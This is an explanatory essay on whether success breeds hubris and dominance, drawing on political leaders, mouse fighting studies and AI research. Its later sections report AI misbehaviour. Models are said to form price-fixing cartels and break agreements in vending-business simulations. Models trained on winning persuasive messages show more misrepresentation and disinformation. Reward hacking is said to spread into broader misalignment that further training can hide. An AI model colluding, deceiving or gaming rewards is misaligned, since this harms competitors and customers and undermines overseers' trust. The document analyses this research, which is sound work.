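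Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) ran experiments in which leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn, and could increase their own pay by reducing the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders made more of these selfish choices when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from. In the second, with 240 participants, selfish choices were most common among powerful leaders whose testosterone was already high. People who scored as more honest started out less selfish, but power still made them more selfish.

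These experiments involved actual decisions, which makes them more convincing than an essay about power. But a leader with more followers may take more because there is more to take, not because the leader has changed. The testosterone result needs independent confirmation, particularly since the similar claim that testosterone makes only dominant men more aggressive still lacks it. No experiment on power has lasted nearly as long as a term of office.

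### Success, time, flattery or selection

Thatcher and Blair, the two postwar British leaders whom Owen and Davidson diagnosed, served the longest and each won three general elections, so the effects of success and time in office are almost impossible to separate. Neither is enough by itself to produce hubris. Harold Wilson led his party into government after four elections and served for nearly eight years in all, yet in his last conference speeches he still credited the party and the government for policy. However, an election defeat in 1970 had interrupted his time in office.

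Self-assertion may depend more on how strong a leader is at the time than on how many victories they have won. Major claimed most often to have decided policy himself during his early years in office, including just after his 1992 election victory, when his position was stronger than it later became. Orbán used "we" more when he gained his two-thirds majority, but his use of it rose no further when he kept that majority. Evidence from so few leaders is only suggestive, but it fits Keltner's theory better than the idea that dominance escalates with each win.

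Flattery is a plausible cause of hubris, but it is harder to measure. Brown and James note that a prime minister's unelected aides gain influence when the prime minister does, and are usually the keenest supporters of a stronger leader. A colleague who can say no may restrain a leader. Thatcher lost one, Whitelaw, at about the time her signs of hubris increased, though she had also just won her third election. *Hubris, ancient and modern* (2026), a review of an essay collection of the same name, summarises a chapter in which Dennis Tourish argues that researchers have put too much blame on the pathologies of business leaders and too little on the organisations that encourage hubris.

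Selection also plays a part. In the same collection, Ana Guinote and Kyoo Hwa Kim argue that some people's dispositions make them more likely to gain power, and that power then inflates their sense of superiority and gives them the means to act on it. Similarly, there is evidence that overconfident managers were more likely to become chief executives. Selection can explain why leaders are more hubristic than other people, but it can't easily explain why the same leader changes between one term and the next, unless the leader was hiding their hubris before.

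Another theory attributes hubris syndrome to stress instead of winning. In *Neurobiological and Neuropsychological Perspectives on the Hubris Syndrome* (2025), Trevor Robbins proposes that the chronic stress of leadership depletes serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline, which impairs the parts of the prefrontal cortex that control decisions, depending on the leader's temperament. Nobody has tested this hypothesis on leaders. If it is correct, a leader under constant pressure would be at more risk than one who keeps winning easily.

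For hubris to sustain itself, it must also help the leader win again. Overconfidence might help in an election campaign, but the symptoms include incompetence and contempt for colleagues, and Thatcher's own colleagues told her to go. A leader's power can still grow through a different feedback loop. Magyari and colleagues note that after 2010 Orbán changed Hungary's electoral laws and constitution in ways that limited challenges to his rule. Each victory then makes the next one easier, whether or not winning has changed the leader's personality.

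### The dispute over the diagnosis

Some critics reject the idea of a diagnosis. Russell quotes a 2009 essay by Seamus MacSuibhne, who argued that leaders growing out of control are a political problem, not a disease. The psychiatrist Simon Wessely warned in 2006 that medical terms can become insults for people whose behaviour is merely difficult. He also asked whether Owen had his more telling insights as a doctor or as a politician.

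Wessely's question is serious because Owen took part in some of the events he diagnosed. He had led a rival party while Thatcher was in office, and he knew Blair personally in the years before the Iraq war. He also co-wrote Garrard's study, which started from a judgement about who had the syndrome. In 2011 he helped found a charity to promote research into the effects of power on personality, according to *Introduction to the topic of Hubris Syndrome* on his website. Russell avoided Bush and Blair in his review because he thought it was too soon to judge them fairly.

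Owen may be right about these leaders, but the people who drew up the symptoms also chose the cases, and they knew which careers had ended badly. A fairer test would give several raters anonymous records from different years of many leaders' careers, without telling them what happened next. If he is right, the hubris scores should rise with time in power, and the raters should agree with one another.

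Selten regards the lack of evidence on whether experts agree about who has hubris syndrome as a central problem, since a syndrome has no scientific standing without such agreement. Researchers usually test agreement by having several clinicians observe the same interview, but this won't work with people who refuse to be interviewed. He suggests following very successful young politicians and business people who agree to take part, and having a panel of experts track heads of government who have held office for more than eight or ten years. The first approach would be more informative, because researchers could measure people's personalities before they gained great power.

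Russell accepted the basic idea but wanted to replace the list of symptoms, partly because no single symptom is essential. He would instead ask whether someone in power is making unwise and risky decisions that harm the people they represent. He also suggested that the deterioration might be an excessive reaction to severe stress, such as an approaching war or the attacks of 11 September 2001. He therefore saw merit in comparing it to an adjustment disorder, which psychiatrists diagnose when someone copes badly with a stressful event. In this explanation, as in Robbins's theory, the main trigger is threat rather than victory.

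Russell replied to MacSuibhne that the diagnostic manuals already describe many disorders as groups of symptoms without assuming a cause, so a syndrome need not be a disease in the strict sense. Owen welcomed Russell's changes and admitted that he lacked the psychiatric experience to settle the criteria himself. He had also said that it doesn't really matter whether hubris syndrome is a separate diagnosis or a type of narcissistic personality disorder. That may be true for a doctor worried about a dangerous leader, but the distinction matters a great deal for the feedback loop, because lifelong narcissism that power merely exposes would not be evidence that winning changes anyone.

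## What success does to artificial learning agents

When a computer program learns from experience, researchers can rerun its training without the victories, which historians can't do with a politician's career. The researchers also know exactly which results earn the program a reward.

An artificial agent might behave more aggressively after success for any of three reasons. Training may have rewarded aggression until it became a habit. Something earlier in a conversation or game may have changed how the agent acts for the rest of that session. Or its underlying drive to control others may have grown, so that it seeks control even when this brings no reward. Experiments clearly show that agents learn such habits in training. They also show changes within a session, but not that winning causes them. There is not yet good evidence of a lasting drive that grows with each success.

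### How a reward strengthens an action

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. In a common version called actor-critic learning, one part of the program chooses actions and another predicts the reward. After each action, the program's preference for that action changes by

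learning rate × (reward − expected reward) × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability with which it chose the action. When there are two actions, an S-shaped curve like the one in the Bonabeau model turns the preference into a probability.

Suppose an agent threatens its opponents half the time and has an expected reward of zero and a learning rate of 0.1. If a threat earns it 5 points, its preference for threatening rises by 0.25, and it will then threaten 56% of the time. This doesn't require a dominance drive, because the agent would have learned to share just as readily if sharing had earned 5 points.

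The increases shrink as the habit forms. Once the agent expects 5 points, getting another 5 changes nothing, much as the dopamine burst in Lin's mice shrank with fighting experience. But a firm habit also fades slowly. If an agent that threatens 95% of the time expects 5 points and loses 10 instead, it will still threaten 94.6% of the time. An agent that threatened only half the time, with the same expectation, would drop to 32%.

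### Six agents playing Chicken

*Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such learning could produce a whole dominance hierarchy. The agents played Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to fight ("hawk") or yield ("dove"). The table shows the points an agent receives.

| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
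|---|---|---|
| Agent plays hawk | −10 | 5 |
| Agent plays dove | −2 | 0 |

If the opponent plays hawk with probability *q*, playing hawk earns 5 − 15*q* points on average and playing dove earns −2*q*, so hawk is the better choice when *q* is below about 38%.

Suppose one agent plays hawk 40% of the time and the other 35%. The more aggressive agent learns to play hawk more often because its opponent is below the 38% mark, while the other learns to yield because its opponent is above it. This positive feedback widens the gap until one agent always fights and the other always yields.

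Rachum and colleagues put six agents in each population and paired them at random. Each agent had its own neural network and saw only its opponent's identity number. The agents learned through PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much behaviour can change in one update. The program did not reward them for rank itself.

The 300 populations settled on 248 different hierarchies, of which 231 were linear and 17 contained cycles, or circular relations. Since at least 17 populations had cycles, at most 283 had linear hierarchies. If chance had picked one of the 720 possible linear orders of six agents for each of 283 populations, we would expect about 234 different orders, close to the 231 observed. Which agent came out on top therefore seems to have been arbitrary.

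The scarcity of cycles is more surprising. Six agents can have 32,768 different sets of pairwise relations, and only 2% of these are linear. If chance had settled each pair separately, nearly every population would have contained a cycle. Something must have carried over from one relationship to another, most likely because each agent used a single network for all its opponents, so learning to play hawk against one made it more likely to play hawk against the rest. That would be a winner effect without any dominance drive. However, Rachum and colleagues did not measure this directly, and some untrained networks may have started out more aggressive than others.

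The agents' aggression levelled off. An agent that dominated three others ended up playing hawk against those three and dove against the other two, so only the top agent was aggressive towards everyone. This selectiveness depended on recognising opponents. Dominance relationships weakened as the researchers replaced more of the identity numbers with random ones.

Trained agents could also pass their hierarchy on. The researchers moved some agents from a settled population into a new one, where untrained agents took over the identity numbers of those left behind. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of the newcomers' relationships with one another matched the original hierarchy, compared with 50% expected by chance. Experienced agents played hawk against their old subordinates' numbers, so a newcomer with such a number lost 10 points whenever it fought back. An agent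 can therefore learn to submit or dominate because of victories that other agents won before it arrived.

In preliminary experiments with faster learning, agents held a rank in these hierarchies for a while and then moved to another. Rachum and colleagues also found similarities to groups of mice, where cycles are least common at the top and bottom of the hierarchy. That comparison is weak evidence, because they chose the learning rate that made the agents most like the mice.

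### Simulated animals that learn from fights

Rachum's agents had no differences in strength. Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, modelled animals that do differ, extending a model that Olof Leimar had published in 2021. Groups of eight animals meet in pairs and choose to be aggressive or to submit, using actor-critic learning. An animal's preference for aggression against a particular opponent is

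*f* × general habit + (1 − *f*) × habit towards this opponent + effect of their apparent difference in strength.

The factor *f* sets how much the animal generalises from one opponent to others. If *f* is 0, beating one opponent doesn't change how the animal treats strangers, so there is no winner effect. If *f* is higher, the animal applies part of what it learned from the win to new opponents. Winner and loser effects are by-products of this generalisation.

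Unlike Rachum's agents, these animals also receive an inborn reward for acting aggressively. The size of this reward is genetic, so it can evolve over generations but stays fixed during an animal's life. An animal that wins therefore learns to fight more readily, but its inborn reward for aggression doesn't increase. McNamara, Dall and colleagues found in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (2024) that inborn biases in how learners value their actions readily evolve in models of competition, including hawk–dove games.

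Leimar and Bshary let the traits of simulated animals evolve, then matched each survivor with an inexperienced stranger of equal strength. Top-ranked animals showed a winner effect, but the loser effect in lower-ranked animals was considerably stronger. The loser effect was strongest when only the top animal gained from its rank and most reproduction did not depend on rank. Under those conditions, a weak animal has little to gain from fighting and does better to give up early.

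The top-ranked animals also took the most damage against equally strong strangers. They had developed a habit of fighting because their opponents mostly backed down, and this habit harmed them when an opponent kept fighting. Within their own groups, most pairs settled dominance in their first contest, and fighting then declined.

In the model, injuries from fighting made an animal weaker in later fights and increased its risk of dying. When Leimar and Bshary removed both harms, the animals evolved to keep fighting and refuse to submit, and no hierarchy formed. Learning alone therefore did not settle the contests when fighting was harmless. In Leimar's 2021 model, very strong winner and loser effects also slowed the formation of hierarchies or even prevented it, especially in large groups.

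### Language models that gamble

A large language model stores what it learned in training as numbers called weights, which normally stay fixed while people use it. While the weights are fixed, winning can affect the model's later behaviour only through the text of the session. The effect ends with the session unless the system saves notes or developers train the model on a record of the session.

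In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. All six are older or smaller than the leading models of 2026. Each started with $100 and played a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so the model lost 10% of each bet on average. In some games every bet was $10, and in others the model chose a stake from $5 to $100. Each model played 3,200 games.

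When the models chose their stakes, the share of their balance that they bet rose by an average of 28% after a win and 58% after a loss. The 28% figure is weak evidence of a winner effect, because the calculation counts every fall in the share as zero. With this method, a model that switched at random between betting 10% and 20% of its balance, regardless of results, would appear to raise its share by an average of 25% after both wins and losses.

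The larger rise after losses is harder to dismiss. A loss shrinks the balance, so the same stake becomes a bigger share of it, but with fixed $10 bets this raised the share by only 10%. A further experiment with Llama also pointed to losses. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when it had to bet $70 every time, 5% when it chose one stake of up to $70 and had to keep it, and 85% when it could choose again each round. It usually stopped after its first loss when it could not change its stake, but played about 16 rounds when it could. This resembles the break-even effect in human gamblers more than a winner effect.

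In a second gambling task, Lee and colleagues asked some models to set a target. These models raised their target during play in nearly half of games, compared with 11% to 17% of games without the request, and they went bankrupt about twice as often. A target that rises during play can't act as a setpoint, but the result doesn't show that winning caused the increases.

In two of the models, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished bold bets from cautious ones. Adding more of it made the models bet a larger share of their balance, and removing it made them bet less. Researchers could look for a winner effect by checking whether a win strengthens the pattern and whether it stays stronger when the model starts an unrelated task.

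### Confidence that rises without a win

Language models can also become more confident during a contest that nobody has won. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 three-round debates between ten models. After each speech, a model privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones, although accurate estimates would average 50%. In 61.7% of debates, both sides ended up at least 75% sure of victory.

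When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their estimates still rose from 50% to 57.1%, mostly between the first and second speeches. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, putting their chances at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

No judge announced a result between rounds, so winning cannot explain the rise in confidence. A test of whether winning makes a model more confident would need a comparison group that goes through the same number of rounds without winning, because confidence might rise anyway.

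Losing an argument does not necessarily lower a model's confidence either. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), pairs of models debated causal questions until they agreed. Models that defended their original answer did not lose confidence, and those that gave way usually became considerably more confident in the answer they had adopted. This does not rule out a loser effect, because the confidence was in an answer rather than in the model's own ability.

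### Competing for customers and voters

Winning can have a lasting effect when developers use it as a training signal. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning versions. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

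The trained models usually won more often against their original versions, and misconduct usually rose too. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem under the simpler training method.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
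| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

Across both methods and five kinds of misconduct, 18 of 20 comparisons showed an increase. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Misconduct sometimes rose with almost no gain in success. After the simpler training, Qwen's sales pitches contained more misrepresentation but beat those of its original version only 50.1% of the time. The study shows that training on winning messages can increase a model's misconduct, but it covers only one round of training, so it can't show whether the misconduct would keep increasing.

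Such habits can be selective. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models learned to direct harmful behaviour at users who were susceptible to it, even when few were. Rachum's agents likewise learned to play hawk only against opponents that gave way.

Business simulations come closer to dominance in the strict sense, because a model can try to control its rivals. In Vending-Bench 2, from the testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). In a version called the Arena, several models compete and can email, trade with and pay one another.

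In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In the Arena, Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices, and in other business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. The slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better, but not necessarily for ethical reasons. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes it turning down a price-fixing deal because it considered the deal risky and probably against the rules.

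Aggressive tactics were not necessary to win. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that GPT-5.5 won an Arena round by offering lower prices and that its conduct was "basically clean". In a July 2026 round, however, GPT-5.6 Sol won after breaking an agreement. It proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). It finished with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a business alone, a figure that some accounts, including the one in Vending Times, mistakenly give as its winning balance.

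These results compare different models, so they show that training affects how a model competes, not that success makes it more ruthless. To test for a winner effect, Andon Labs could randomly assign runs of the same model to an easy or a hard first six months, then compare the model's conduct under identical conditions in the next six.

### When misconduct spreads

A habit may also spread beyond the situation in which a model learned it. During training, some models learn to cheat, for example by exploiting flaws in the tests that score their work, which researchers call reward hacking. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Taylor and colleagues and by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which learning to reward hack led to misconduct in other situations. This kind of spread is called emergent misalignment.

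Other experiments produce the same effect without rewarding cheating, by training a model on examples of bad behaviour. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 sets of such examples and tested them for eight kinds of misconduct, including deception and hostility to humans, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. Misconduct spread to unrelated subjects. It hardly increased in comparison models trained on the same questions with good answers, so the bad answers caused the spread, not the extra training.

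Models with almost the same overall rate of misconduct could misbehave in very different ways. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues, in which models trained on insecure computer code tended to seek control, while those trained on bad advice tended to make harmful recommendations. Researchers disagree about why the misconduct spreads. Some think training strengthens a generally bad character the model can play, some think the model picks up the intent the examples imply, and others think the training process itself is the cause.

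Further training may only hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave almost no bad answers to ordinary questions, but when the researchers asked for answers in a code-like format, 22.3% were bad. Code-like prompts could also bring back the misconduct in models trained on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 harmless examples. A model might likewise seem to have lost a domineering habit until it meets a situation like the one in which it learned the habit.

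Emergent misalignment is the closest of these findings to a lasting drive, because it persists between conversations and affects tasks unlike those in training. But a model that has learned to behave badly in many settings does not necessarily get worse each time bad behaviour succeeds. Dubiński and colleagues measured the models' behaviour after training had stopped, when further successes could no longer change the weights. A stronger test would be to train a model through many rounds of competition and, after each round, put it in new situations where controlling others earned no reward. If the model tried to take control more often after each round of wins, but not after equally long training without wins, success would have strengthened something more general than a habit.

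## What happens when an animal or a model never loses

Some of the longest winning streaks that researchers have staged are in mice. Natalia Kudryavtseva and her colleagues study male mice that win a fight every day for about three weeks, roughly twice as long as the ten-day streaks Lin's team staged. *Positive fighting experience, addiction-like state, and relapse* reviews more than 30 years of this work. Predictions beyond three weeks have to come from mathematical rules, which differ on whether an undefeated animal's drive levels off.

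### Three weeks of daily wins

*Molecular Implications of Repeated Aggression* (Bondar, Boyarskikh and colleagues, 2009) describes the method. Two males of equal weight live in a cage divided by a transparent partition with holes, so they can see, hear and smell each other but not touch. Once a day, the researchers remove the partition for up to ten minutes, and they end each fight after about three minutes. Within two or three meetings, one male does all the attacking and the other only defends himself. From the fourth day on, the researchers move each loser to a different winner's cage after every fight, so each winner keeps his home and meets a new, already beaten opponent every day.

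After such a streak, a mouse may attack females, juveniles, much heavier males and males that have already submitted, according to *Altered Hippocampal Neurogenesis and Amygdalar Neuronal Activity in Adult Mice* (Smagin, Park and colleagues, 2015). Winners also make repetitive movements, such as sudden turns with jumps. They seem more anxious too, though the evidence varies by strain. In one strain, winners spent 12% of their time on the exposed arms of a raised maze, compared with 39% for mice that had not fought. In another, winners spent slightly more time there than the controls, but the difference could be due to chance.

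Not every winner becomes this violent. Smagin, Galyamina and colleagues (2022) selected only the mice with the strongest and least controllable aggression for their study of gene activity, *Altered Expression of Genes Associated with Major Neurotransmitter Systems*. These mice paused their attacks only to rest briefly. The other winners usually stopped when the loser submitted or lay still.

The mice also sorted themselves into winners and losers, so the winners may have differed from other mice from the start. Bondar's control mice had lived alone for five days without fighting, so comparing winners with them can't separate the effect of winning from the effect of fighting every day. A better control group would fight just as often but win only half the time.

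### After two weeks without a fight

Kudryavtseva's group has found that mice become more aggressive when the fights stop after a winning streak. If the drive to dominate faded between wins, they should become less aggressive. Smagin and colleagues tested eight mice at the end of a 21-day streak and again after two weeks without fights. The average delay before the first attack fell from about 113 seconds to 42, and the time spent attacking in a ten-minute test rose from about 27 seconds to 60. Each attack also lasted nearly twice as long. The number of attacks rose too, but not by enough to rule out chance.

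These mice may have been unusually subdued on the day of the first test. In Bondar's experiment, 11 mice that had just won their twentieth fight, without a rest period, attacked after 42 seconds on average and spent 81 seconds attacking. The eight rested mice were therefore only as aggressive as other mice in the same programme were without a rest. Smagin and colleagues had no comparison group that kept fighting during the two weeks.

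The group has found the increase more than once, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Modeling fighting deprivation effect in mouse repeated aggression paradigm* reports it in mice with 20 wins, as do Kudryavtseva, Smagin and colleagues (2025) in *Neurotransmitter Genes in the Nucleus Accumbens*. But the 2025 study again concentrated on the most aggressive winners, so its results may not apply to other winners.

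Each winner spent the break beside a beaten male that he could see and smell but not reach, and Bondar and colleagues suggest that this may have kept him alert and aggressive. Another laboratory's work makes this plausible. *Translational models of adaptive and excessive fighting* (Covington, Newman and colleagues, 2019) describes mice that learned to press for the chance to fight. Over about a month, the researchers lengthened the wait for an intruder from one second to ten minutes. When the intruder arrived, these mice attacked much more fiercely than usual, but they fought normally when an intruder appeared in their home cage without warning.

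Covington and colleagues suggest that arousal and the expectation of a reward together make the fight fiercer, much as frustration does. If the same is true of Kudryavtseva's mice, the increase after the break may come from waiting rather than from a permanent rise in their drive. Researchers could test this by housing some of the winners alone during the break.

### Dopamine and drugs that stop working

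Bondar and colleagues measured gene activity in the ventral tegmental area, a reward region whose cells release dopamine. In mice that had won 20 times, three genes were more active than in the controls. *Th* codes for the enzyme that limits how fast cells make dopamine, *Dat1* for the protein that clears dopamine after its release, and *Snca* for a protein that helps cells store and release it. After 14 days without fights, *Th* and *Dat1* were still more active, but *Snca* no longer differed significantly from the controls. This suggests a lasting change, although each group had only 7 to 11 mice.

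Other changes mostly reversed. In the nucleus accumbens, another reward region, Kudryavtseva and colleagues found 2,629 genes whose activity differed from the controls after 20 days of winning, but only 1,111 after the break. Even the smaller number may exaggerate the lasting effect, because the researchers counted any gene whose difference had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. At that threshold, a test of 15,000 genes would produce about 750 false positives. *Th* activity also followed a different pattern in this region, rising during the streak and then falling below the control level during the break.

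Activity in the hippocampus did not rise steadily during the streak either. Smagin and colleagues counted cells containing c-Fos, a protein that marks recent nerve-cell activity. Winners had more of these cells than controls after ten days, fewer after 21 days than after ten, and fewer than controls after the break. But the winners kept producing extra new cells in the same region through the break.

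After many days of winning, some drugs no longer reduce aggression in mice. In a 2022 paper by Smagin and colleagues, haloperidol, an antipsychotic that blocks dopamine receptors, reduced aggression in mice that had been winning for two days but not in mice that had been winning for 20. Naltrexone, which blocks the receptors for the brain's own opioids, showed the same pattern. The researchers propose that repeated winning keeps the dopamine and opioid systems so active that their receptors become less sensitive, which they compare to drug tolerance. They describe the mice as being in an "addiction-like" state.

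Haloperidol may also fail because experienced fighters no longer need dopamine to attack, as Lin's laboratory independently found. Blocking dopamine receptors might therefore not calm them even if the receptors had not changed. Lin thinks drugs that target dopamine may also work poorly in people with a long history of aggression, but she cautions in NYU Langone Health's *Findings May Shed Light on Waning Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs* that this needs more research in humans.

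The loss of sensitivity to naltrexone can be temporary. Bondar, Smagin and Kudryavtseva (2011) found that the drug worked again after a period without fights. In other experiments, the same group found that mice were more aggressive after such a break, so resistance to the drug is a poor measure of how strong a mouse's drive has become.

### What nobody has tested

Nearly all the evidence on three-week streaks comes from Kudryavtseva's group and its collaborators. Other laboratories have confirmed the early rise in aggression. In *Arc-Expressing Accessory Olfactory Bulb Interneurons Support Chemosensory Social Behavioral Plasticity*, male mice met an intruder on eight successive days and attacked more often by days five to seven. We need independent experiments of 20 days or more, and streaks of 50 or 100 wins, to find out whether aggression levels off. Few of the existing studies cover females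 or species other than mice.

As in Lin's experiments, the daily opponents were easy to beat, so the results don't show how a long streak affects a mouse's chances against an equal. A mouse that attacks a much heavier male is more ready to fight, but it will probably lose.

### Three rules for an undefeated agent

A simple calculation shows why the length of the streak matters. Suppose an agent starts with a dominance drive of 1 and wins every contest. In each round, a win increases the drive, while 5% of any excess over 1 fades. The rule is

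new drive = old drive + gain from the win − 0.05 × (old drive − 1).

The outcome depends on how a model calculates the gain from a win. Hickey and Davidsen distinguish additive models, in which each win adds a fixed amount, from multiplicative ones, in which the gain is proportional to one contestant's current strength. The table gives one additive example and two in which the gain is a percentage of the winner's own drive.

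| Gain from each win | After 10 wins | After 20 | After 50 | After 100 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 0.3 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7 |
| 3% of the drive | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 8% of the drive | 1.9 | 3.1 | 10.0 | 49.6 | None |

If each win adds a fixed 0.3 to the drive, the drive settles at 7. At that level it is 6 above its baseline, and the 5% of this excess that fades equals the 0.3 gained. If each win instead raises the drive by 3%, it settles at 2.5. At 8%, the gain is always larger than the loss, so the drive keeps rising.

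With a fixed gain *a* and a fading rate *f*, the final drive is 1 + *a*/*f*. With a growth rate *g* instead of a fixed gain, it is *f*/(*f* − *g*), provided that *g* is smaller than *f*. When *g* is close to *f*, a small increase in *g* raises the final drive a lot. With 5% fading, for example, the final drive is 5 if growth is 4% and 50 if growth is 4.9%.

After 20 wins, the drive that will settle at 7 is still higher than the one that will grow forever, which doesn't overtake it until the thirty-sixth win. A researcher who compared only the size of the increase after 20 days could therefore mistake the stable loop for the runaway one. Measuring whether each win adds more than the one before would be more informative, but it requires more precise measurements than Kudryavtseva's group has published. For example, the average delay before the first attack was 113 seconds, with a standard error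 of 54 seconds.

None of these rules predicts what happened to the mice during their break. If each round lasts a day, the excess drive fades by 5% a day, so two weeks without wins should remove about half of it. Either the drive fades much more slowly in these mice, or waiting beside a rival increases aggression, which the rules leave out. If the drive doesn't fade at all, each win raises it permanently, even under the fixed-gain rule.

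### Learning from surprise

An undefeated animal may also gain less from each successive win, because each one changes its expectations less. Suppose an agent starts by expecting to win half its contests, and each win closes 20% of the gap between its expectation and certain victory. The gap falls from 0.5 to 0.4 after one win, 0.32 after two and about 0.05 after ten, when the agent expects to win roughly 95% of the time.

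If the drive grows in proportion to surprise, it can fall during an unbroken winning streak. Suppose the first win adds 0.3 to the drive, later wins add less as the surprise shrinks, and 5% of the excess still fades each round. The drive then peaks just below 2 after nine wins and falls to about 1.2 by the fiftieth.

In *Learning your own strength*, Fawcett and Johnstone (2010) reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model. They predict that winner and loser effects change with age and experience. In their model, each animal is either strong or weak but does not know which, and learns from its fights. Young animals have the most to gain from finding out, so they should be more aggressive than experienced ones, and a win should affect them more.

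For an animal that has won all *n* of its fights, Fawcett and Johnstone's formula gives the odds of being strong as

(*p*₁/*p*₀) × (*x*₁/*x*₀)^*n*.

Here *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the shares of strong and weak animals in the population, and *x*₁ and *x*₀ are their chances of winning a fight. Suppose half of all animals and half of the opponents willing to fight are strong, and a weak animal beats a strong one 10% of the time. Strong animals then win 70% of their fights and weak ones 30%. An animal should be 70% sure that it is strong after one win, 93% sure after three wins, and more than 99.9% sure after ten.

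Its expected chance of winning the next fight rises much less, from 50% to 58% after one win and 67% after three. It can never exceed 70%, because even an animal that is certainly strong will sometimes meet another strong one. The animals in the model also remember only a limited number of fights. Once that memory is full, their readiness to fight stops changing, so it is an assumption built into the model that behaviour settles.

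In the killifish that Lan and Hsu studied, a recent contest affected earlier winners less than earlier losers, which fits the prediction that experience weakens the winner effect. The near-zero effect among chess players who have played thousands of games fits too. *Effects of age and experience on contest behavior in the burying beetle* found that neither age nor experience changed the result of a male's second contest, but this finding is less helpful because the beetles showed hardly any winner effect that experience could have weakened.

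What an animal learns from winning should also depend on whom it beats. Perkes and Laskowski (2025), in *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects*, simulated animals that estimate their own size and put more effort into contests they expect to win. Winning raises an animal's estimate, and the extra effort that follows makes another win more likely. But beating a larger opponent raises the estimate more than beating a smaller one, and further contests bring it back towards the truth. In groups, the smaller animals soon learned to give up quickly, and contests became less intense.

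Effort can't increase without limit either, so confidence can help an animal win close contests but can't make up for a large difference in strength. With the model's standard settings, an animal of size 50 making the greatest possible effort beats a rival of the same size making half that effort about 90% of the time. Against a rival of size 80 making the same half effort, it wins about 29% of the time.

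Perkes and Laskowski compared this kind of learning with a simpler rule that ignores the opponent. Under that rule, every win moves an animal's estimate of its own size part of the way towards the maximum, so an animal that beat only weak opponents would eventually conclude that it was as large as an animal can be. Kudryavtseva's winners met beaten males every day and then attacked much heavier ones, which seems to fit this rule better than accurate learning. However, they may have attacked without judging their chances at all.

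### When belief settles but behaviour does not

An agent's belief in its ability can level off, as it does for an unbiased learner in the Gervais and Odean model, while its behaviour continues to escalate. One reason is that it may pick more targets. Suppose a win earns 10 points and a loss takes away 15, so a contest is worthwhile only when the chance of winning is above 60%. An agent that expects to win half the time will leave strangers alone, but one that expects to win 95% of the time will challenge every stranger it meets. Even after its confidence has almost stopped rising, the number of individuals it dominates can keep growing for as long as it finds new ones.

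The agent may also fight more often. Winners that beat their opponents quickly have time for more contests, and some animals seek them out. *Dopamine modulation of aggression* describes experiments in which aggressive mice came to prefer the chamber where they had attacked an intruder. Covington and colleagues note that some insects, fish, reptiles and mammals will work for the chance to attack an opponent. In the NYU experiments, mice that had won more clashes later started more fights.

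More frequent contests can make a stable loop unstable if fading depends on time. If each win increases the drive by 3% and the agent wins once per round, the drive settles at 2.5. With two wins per round, it grows by about 6% while only 5% of the excess fades, so it never settles, even though the agent responds to each win as before.

The danger is greater if the drive determines how often the agent fights. Suppose the agent has one contest per round when its drive is 1, two when its drive is 2, and so on. If each win still adds 0.3, wins add 30% to the drive each round while only 5% fades, so the drive grows without limit instead of settling at 7. To keep it stable, each win would have to add less than 0.05.

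### What limits an animal

A real animal can't keep fighting more and more often, because even winners get injured. *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies* examined 135 winners of first contests between young pigs. Winners had about 22 more skin lesions for each extra kilogram the loser weighed. An undefeated animal that moved on to stronger opponents would therefore be injured more even if it kept winning. In the mouse experiments, the researchers removed much of this risk by supplying beaten opponents and stopping the fights early.

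Fighting also uses energy and takes time away from feeding and mating. Even animals that keep winning eventually weaken with age, though Kudryavtseva's mice were only 10 to 12 weeks old when their experiments began and had little time to decline. High testosterone has costs too, as the challenge hypothesis holds, and testosterone can't rise above a physiological maximum.

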